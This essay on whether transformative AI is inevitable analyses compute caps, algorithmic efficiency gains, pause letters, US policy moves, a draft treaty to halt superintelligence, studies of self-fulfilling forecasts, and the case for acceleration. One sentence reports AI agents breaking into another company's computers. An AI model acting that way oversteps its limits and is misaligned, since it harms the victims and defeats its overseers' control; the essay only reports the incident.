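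In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an American official who considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

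Distillation is a cheap way for AI developers to follow a leader, but it requires a more capable model to learn from. It is therefore good evidence that no company or country can keep a capability to itself for long, but also a reason to doubt that the followers would have got as far by now if the leaders had stopped.

### Better algorithms and fixed limits

The number of capable actors will grow if training becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast training is getting cheaper with the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) and b is the quality of its algorithms. They compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way and found an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell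 each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Suppose that a capability needs 10^26 operations to train today, and that better methods cut this number sixfold each year. A law that banned training above 10^24 operations would at first block the capability, which would need a hundred times the legal limit. After log 100/log 6 years, or about 2.6, anyone with the right methods could obtain it legally.

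To prevent that, regulators would have to divide the cap by six every year and inspect ever smaller computers. A graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. At the same rate of progress, in just under six years that would be enough to reach the capability that now takes 10^26 operations.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, and their second method gives a central estimate of 9. Peter Barnett cites estimates between 3 and 60.

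| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time until the capability falls below a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The table may understate how effective caps would be, because it assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. If most innovations help only in large training runs, a limit on compute would also make better algorithms harder to discover.

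*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability is compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. Capability then stops rising soon after compute does. But people working with fixed compute might learn to make much better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past rates come from a period in which compute grew freely, so they are a poor guide to what would happen under a cap, and I would treat the 2.6 years as a warning rather than a forecast.

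A December disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish makes the warning more serious. He said the company had trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. He also said that a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point for California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

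On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on limiting compute (*backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26.

AI may also be speeding up the search for better methods. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

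### Letters, bans and delays

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused and no government intervened. Musk launched his own AI company that July. He has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen even without him, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

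The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It soon had tens of thousands of signatories. The statement did not say who should enforce the prohibition or how, which probably made it easier for people to sign and for governments to ignore.

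On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market without a new law. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and it restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones.

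On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for development to stop.

Amodei took up the theme in September with a three-step plan, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call.

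The White House adopted part of the plan. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The accord supports steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. In December the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The White House has shown less interest in legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's later proposal for a law as "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

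China has moved less. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help after an accident, but it does not limit what anyone can train. In November, neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which included promises of outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Amodei's plan also calls for China to cooperate with the United States while the United States restricts its supply of chips, and those restrictions are unlikely to make agreement easier.

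In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and wider measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later models. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

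Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts such optimism instead of arguing for it. His reasons alone don't show that a pause is infeasible. Two concern only whether a pause would be good, and the one about authoritarian states makes it infeasible only if no agreement with them is possible. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

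Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

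The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small at least partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

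A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These figures all come from one uncertain model, but the ranking is plausible. Delaying one training run hurts the company considerably and changes the world's timetable very little, whereas a rule about how companies use their new models slows the research itself.

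In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different kind of limit. Laboratories would agree on levels of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and would not pass each level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on loss does not become weaker as algorithms improve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He supports shared measures, but he thinks a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks of using loss. For instance, pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a company could presumably respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

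Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that it would make some existing AI illegal. That is hard to avoid if a ban has to take effect before anyone builds superintelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

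### A treaty to stop superintelligence

An American law would not bind China. Scher and three colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development everywhere, possibly for decades.

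| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and methods from an official list |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
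| Running existing models | Allowed |

These limits are low enough to forbid anyone from again training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 operations. The proposed treaty sets cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

To verify compliance, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few plants that make them. Inspectors would then check that data centres were running old models and not training new ones. China and the United States would each have a veto over decisions and could conduct their own checks, since neither would rely on the other's word. As a last resort, if they came to distrust the monitoring, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off,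 though Peter Barnett points out that this would also end the economic benefits of existing AI.

The rule about small clusters works by making prohibited training too slow. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need at least two years to reach 10^24 operations, or about four years at half speed. But they could pass 10^22 in little more than a week, so the lower threshold depends on owners reporting honestly. Someone might also link many small clusters over the internet, which the treaty tries to prevent by limiting the clusters' memory and the speed of the connections between them.

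Limiting hardware would not be enough because algorithms would keep improving. At today's efficiency, 16 H100s would need 200 years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations. After three years of sixfold annual gains, they would need about 11 months. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification, while allowing work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

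I think this is the weakest part of the plan. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, even though it employed tens of thousands of people. A secret AI programme would also need many chips, which would make it easier to find, but it would need fewer as methods improved. States might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and then even a state with nothing to hide would struggle to convince its rivals of that.

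AI that can do research makes control even harder, because interviews with human researchers would no longer reveal where the work was happening. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control who runs it, and a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Even if a government deleted the model, nobody could prove to other states that no copy remained. The largest open models are only about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive.

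Scher and colleagues judged that their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that delay could change this. If METR is right about how much faster Anthropic now works, a treaty signed today might already have to restrict how people use existing models, which the original plan was meant to avoid.

The paper also acknowledges other weaknesses in the treaty. It leaves existing data centres standing, so a country that openly broke the agreement could resume training quickly. A new approach to AI might need far fewer chips. No government is yet willing to sign. Malo Bourgon, one of MIRI's leaders, said the same in testimony to Canadian members of parliament (openparliament.ca), but argued that countries should develop the ability to stop in case they later want to.

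Others have proposed less demanding agreements. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, by signatories of the superintelligence statement, suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Each country could check the other's compliance fairly well by satellite, judging by the work on Horinger, but the limit would not restrict how existing chips are used.

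*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. This would directly slow the research that makes a fixed cap less effective, while letting companies keep selling AI services. But auditors would have to distinguish capabilities research from other work inside each company, which is much harder than counting cooling towers. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

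### When restraint works and when it backfires

Whether these measures would be wise is a separate question. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to hold back when the risks are too high. The last matters because safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it. He writes that critics who accept that slowing down might be necessary for humanity to survive, but reject it anyway, are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it does prove necessary.

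Carlsmith thinks an ideal civilization would restrain AI a good deal, and that the hard questions are about what real governments can do. Restraint is most feasible when it targets chips, because frontier AI needs many of them and their supply chain is concentrated. It also needs serious political will. There is little of that now, but he expects that this could change dramatically as AI begins to transform people's lives, and he notes that countries have made efforts on this scale before. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both.

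Restraint is least feasible when it has to stop research on algorithms, which is harder to observe or prevent. Any chips outside an agreement's control can do more each year as methods improve, so the agreement may work only for a limited time. How long it works depends on the uncertain rates in the table of efficiency gains.

Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets development continue once it is safe enough. A halt is simpler to design, but if it is temporary, governments must decide during the halt how to use the time for safety research and who may approve the next step. An international body that judged the safety of new models might need access to their algorithms, which countries would be reluctant to share with rivals. This can make a temporary halt harder to negotiate than an indefinite one.

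He describes several ways restraint could do more harm than good. An agreement that puts all advanced AI under a few authorities may give them too much power, a danger he takes especially seriously. Democracies might hold back while authoritarian states do not. Badly designed rules might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. A long pause could also lead to an "overhang", in which progress builds up and then arrives all at once, before society has time to adapt. Lifland answers the worry about authoritarian states by making restraint conditional. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China was determined to race.

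These dangers are reasons to design restraint carefully, but they don't show that it is impossible, since several of them arise only if restraint works well enough to change who holds power. Carlsmith most strongly recommends creating the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". For example, governments could begin tracking chips now, even if they disagreed about whether they would ever want to stop. Tracking would require much less sacrifice than a pause, but it would also give governments new powers that they could abuse.

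Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint impossible and judges how easily people could reverse each one. He considers better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Chips would be difficult to recover once they had spread too widely to track. But governments could still reverse states' refusal to accept inspections, AI companies' political influence and the lack of enforcement. On this account, many of the present obstacles to a treaty are political and people could still remove them, but the technical obstacles grow more permanent each year.

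Nobody has yet tested whether the leading countries could give up superintelligence for good. The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement persuaded nobody with the power to act, so no ban was tried. Still, human decisions do affect when AI arrives. The Commerce Department removed two models for as long as it chose, export controls have kept Huawei years behind, and Anthropic put off a training run while its rivals continued. But the two pauses lasted only weeks, and the export controls restrain a rival rather than the country imposing them, so none of these examples shows whether rivals could all hold back together for decades.

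Defenders of inevitability can reply that governments have not even tried to restrain AI development, although AI agents have already broken into another company's computers. This is evidence of how little political will there was in 2026. The evidence for inevitability would be much stronger if the United States and China had signed a treaty to restrain AI and it had failed.

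## Studies of how belief in inevitability affects decisions

Political will may be scarce partly because the people who could restrain AI expect to fail. If so, believing that transformative AI is inevitable makes it more likely. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, named this pattern the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money.

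### How a forecast could hasten AI

For AI, the process would begin when people with authority on the subject announce that human-level AI is coming soon. Investors then pay for chips and data centres, and researchers join the laboratories where they expect to do the most important work. As the effort grows, some opponents decide they have already lost, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of handicapping their own companies. Each advance makes the forecast look more credible, which attracts more money, and the technology arrives sooner than it otherwise would. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes much of this loop in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* and adds that other kinds of AI research lose funds and people to the favoured kind.

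Elon Musk may be an example, since he has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would go on without him. In the earlier illustration, increasing the number of independent developers from three to 20 raised the chance of success within a decade from 45% to 98%. A belief that draws in new developers could therefore make success much more likely.

Belief can also change what existing rivals do. In the assurance game from the earlier table, a state that sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 3.0 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. If its estimate drops to 40%, it expects 2.0 from holding back and 2.4 from racing, so it races. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to, without anyone being irrational or dishonest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the forecast doesn't change the decision,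 because racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does.

But believing that a hard technology is inevitable cannot make it easy to build. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, and some funders withdrew when early results disappointed. Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. For example, the fear that civilian nuclear programmes would spread nuclear weapons led governments to take precautions.

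If the loop is real, it counts against the strongest form of the inevitability claim, because an event that will happen whatever people decide does not depend on anyone believing in it. The loop is compatible with the weaker claim that somebody would eventually build transformative AI anyway, and that belief only brings the date forward.

### The Senate hearings

Legislators are among the people whose beliefs would matter most. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and sorted passages of their testimony into themes. Three themes stood out: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies build it in the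 service of American values.

William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", arguing that anyone can obtain the algorithms and send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Sam Altman did not call AI inevitable, but Leach finds that assumption in the choice he described. Altman's two options were to release AI gradually so that society can adjust, or to build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once, and he did not include the option of not building it.

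The clearest link between belief in inevitability and policy comes from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. In the second hearing, he said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for the pause. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to assume that laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI were unachievable. Leach adds that this assumption makes a legislator's job easier.

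That reading goes too far. Comparing AI to a gold rush without law enforcers is an argument for regulating it. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a plan to license developers of advanced AI, and Altman had proposed a licensing agency at the first hearing. Blumenthal and Altman both apparently thought that AI was coming and that the government should regulate it. Blumenthal's forecast was also correct. When he spoke in July 2023, four months after the letter calling for a pause, no leading laboratory had paused. His remark may have discouraged people who wanted a pause, but a transcript cannot show whether it did.

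Leach gives representative examples but does not count how many witnesses called AI inevitable or how many disagreed, so it is hard to tell how dominant the theme was. The paper's figures for industry influence are also inconsistent. It states that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them as members of the technology industry and five more as having partial or former ties to it.

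Leach also sees a contradiction in industry testimony that AI is unstoppable yet so fragile that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if, for example, the first means that AI will arrive regardless and the second means that American rules will affect which country leads. But a witness who argues this way concedes that law can shape the outcome.

### Who gains from the story

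In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett examined how two company leaders present the future. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, is about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the following month, is about ten times as long. Barkett read both closely for what they include, leave out and take for granted, and found the same four techniques in each. Altman and Amodei distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, and they present AGI as the next stage of human progress. They also admit risks without letting them change their conclusions, and make companies like their own seem necessary while saying almost nothing about those companies' commercial interests.

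The evidence of a belief in inevitability is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked". But he also writes that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", the last of which can fail. In the main passage that Barkett quotes from Amodei, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up. This is a hedged claim about politics and doesn't imply that AI is unstoppable. The essay didn't commit Amodei to developing AI at full speed either, since by 2026 he was proposing laws to slow development.

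Barkett argues that two rivals with good reasons to sound different would not write so similarly unless their position in the industry pushed them to. Two essays are limited evidence for this, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may partly explain the similarity. Barkett also says the analysis covers how the essays work, not whether they persuaded anyone.

O'Sullivan more directly accuses companies of profiting from "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that their leaders make themselves look indispensable by warning of catastrophe, justify enormous spending by racing, and deflect democratic oversight by claiming a special responsibility. When such people say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". His best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft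 offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. The episode shows how much power investors and staff had over one company's board, but it is much weaker evidence that talk of inevitability gave them that power.

Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, concludes more modestly that AI companies have an obvious interest in the claim that AI is inevitable, and that listeners should notice who is making it. He also points out that smartphones seemed a fact of life for teenagers until American school districts began to ban them. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a technology's place in society is fixed, though the bans only restricted where children could use phones and did not stop companies from making them.

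A belief can be useful to the people who hold it and still be true. Decades before any company could raise money on the idea, Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman machines were certain to arrive. Campaigners for a ban need their supporters to think that a ban could work, but this does not prove that it could not. When people benefit from a claim, that is a reason to check it more carefully against the kinds of evidence already discussed, such as the number of capable developers and the record of past restraint. Barkett concedes much of this by writing that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

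A forecast of failure can also be honest advice. An adviser who expects a moratorium to collapse within a year should tell the minister, who might otherwise fail to prepare for the AI that arrives anyway. But honesty is harder to judge when the advice affects the result. In an assurance game, "everyone will race" and "everyone will hold back" would each come true if all the players believed it, so accuracy alone gives an adviser no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. An adviser can help by stating the conditions on which a forecast depends. "China will not stop unless it can inspect American data centres" may be just as pessimistic about the present as "nobody can stop this", but it names a condition the minister can try to negotiate.

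### Experiments on favouring what seems likely

Psychologists have tested, on subjects other than AI, whether people come to like what they expect. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans and Democrats rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. However, the Democrats' shift towards Bush was weak and not quite statistically significant, and people without a party showed no reliable change.

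People could also tell from the forecasts which candidate was more popular, and that alone might have swayed them. For their second study, Kay and colleagues therefore told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either very large or small, and either an increase or a decrease. The more likely a large change seemed, the better students rated it, even if it was an increase. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to its rating. Students still much preferred decreases to increases, so those who thought a large increase was likely only disliked it less.

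Expecting a change seems to affect people's attitudes less than the change itself does. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes three field studies by Kristin Laurin. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than those surveyed a week earlier. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked in those places before the ban. For the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, their attitudes to him were nearly twice as likely to have improved as to have worsened. Attitudes improved even among people who disapproved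 of his performance at the ceremony.

There seems to be no direct replication of either paper. Laurin registered the plan for the Trump study in advance, which makes that result more credible, but some related findings have not replicated. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, records in *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* that Japanese experiments in 2026 failed to reproduce a different effect that Kay and others reported in 2005. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss their own failure to reproduce a standard result on cognitive dissonance, one of the theories behind the 2002 experiments, but they do not think it refutes the theory. The size of the effect varies by issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that American support for abortion rights rose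 in the year after the Supreme Court protected them, while the Court's decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

If these results hold for AI, people who hear that it is certain to transform their lives may object to it somewhat less, as the self-fulfilling account requires. But the same psychology could help efforts to restrain AI. Two of Laurin's three cases were bans, and Laurin concluded that polls taken before a new policy takes effect overestimate the opposition it will face afterwards. A limit on AI that looks unpopular in advance might become acceptable once it is in force.

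### What the public believes about AI

The psychological effect is evidently too weak to stop Americans from wanting limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A majority expected superhuman AI, and very few thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never arrive. Yet nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. At least about a quarter of adults must therefore both expect superhuman AI and want strict regulation. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but independent polls have found similar views. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

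Americans may be more fatalistic about their government than about AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Fox News poll in which a larger share than in 2023 doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Someone with this doubt might support a law in a survey but do nothing to help pass it.

Researchers have hardly studied whether belief in inevitability changes support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to explain support for slowing AI in terms of trust in institutions and perceived risk. The opening survey questions in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover whether AI is a risk, how predictable its consequences are and whether it needs regulation, but not whether anyone could prevent its development.

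The closest experiment tested how people respond to different forecast dates for transformative AI. ScienceBlog reports that in March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 US adults that it might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Because every forecast assumed that transformative AI would arrive, the experiment cannot show how people respond when they learn that its arrival depends on policy. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same date and telling only half of them that governments could still prevent transformative AI.

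Even a clear result from such an experiment might not apply to the officials who make decisions about AI. Kay and Laurin studied people judging events that they had little power to change, whereas a president or a senator can change what happens to AI and has advisers to challenge a bad forecast. That could make officials less likely to accept an outcome merely because they expect it, although they might instead accept it more readily, because believing that AI is inevitable gives them an excuse to avoid a hard decision.

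## Whether inevitability is a reason for optimism

Some people who think nobody can stop transformative AI see this as good news. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by saying that little can stand in the way of full automation and that "[w]e should be glad."

### The case for acceleration

Barnett and colleagues want people to speed up full automation because they think its benefits will far outweigh its downsides. They expect great material wealth, unprecedented invention, and medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. They think AI might also end chronic pain and increase people's capacity for joy. In its launch statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, their company promises to realize this potential "as soon as possible".

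If full automation is inevitable, nobody can choose to keep human labour necessary forever, but that does not make automation good. People can still choose between sooner and later, and someone who thinks automation is good on balance may prefer later, just as a family glad to be getting a new house may want the wiring tested before they move in. To get from "good" to "the sooner the better", Barnett and colleagues must also assume that haste would do no more harm than delay, and they do not argue for this.

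The argument for inevitability offers little support even for the claim that the result will be good. Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* complains that this claim gets a paragraph and a half of possibilities, with no evidence, after a long argument for inevitability. Drago adds that Matthew Barnett has himself predicted that wages will probably fall below subsistence within a century, which would leave most people dependent on investments, governments or charity. These replies show that the case for a good outcome is incomplete, but they don't show that the outcome would be bad, and Keller thinks the odds of a good future are decent.

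Keller is also more of a technological determinist than most critics of the essay, and accepts that some outcomes are inevitable. Britain, for example, was too small to keep a distant empire permanently. Yet Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that all three would become independent, but that prediction would not have helped a family caught in the violence in Punjab in 1947.

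Even if AI is certain to arrive, people can still change when it arrives, which other technologies come first, and who builds it with what precautions. Whether speed is good depends on how it affects each of these and on how near the most powerful systems are. Mowshowitz notes that the founders of Mechanize did not expect superintelligence until about 2045, and grants that their plan could make sense if they are right. In that case, ordinary automation would bring benefits long before the most dangerous systems existed. If superintelligence is close, the same work mostly shortens the time left to prepare. Ege Erdil, one of the founders, still gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026).

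### What a year of delay costs

The best argument for speed is that people are dying now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) stresses that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, delaying it by a year would be one of the deadliest decisions anyone has ever made. Even if cures took ten years after superintelligence to reach patients, postponing superintelligence by a year would still postpone the cures by a year.

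A rough example shows how to weigh these deaths against safety. Suppose the technology would either prevent all deaths or cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that only people now alive count. During a one-year delay, 0.75% of them would die. The delay would save as many lives, on average, as are lost during it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.25%.

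The table shows how the answer moves when one assumption changes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| The original example, with a low initial risk | 0.75 points |
| The initial risk is 50% | 0.38 points |
| The technology would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| It would give those it saves 10 more years, and a catastrophe would cost each victim 40 | 0.19 points |
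| Ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| There is a 5% chance that the delay outlasts everyone now alive | 5.7 points |

The second row uses Irving's estimate, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), of about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. A higher initial risk reduces the number of lives lost by waiting, because half of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

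Counting life-years instead of lives makes little difference if the technology would stop ageing, since an old person would then gain about as many years as a young one. It matters if the technology would cure diseases but not stop ageing, because most people who die in any year are old and would gain fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe would lose.

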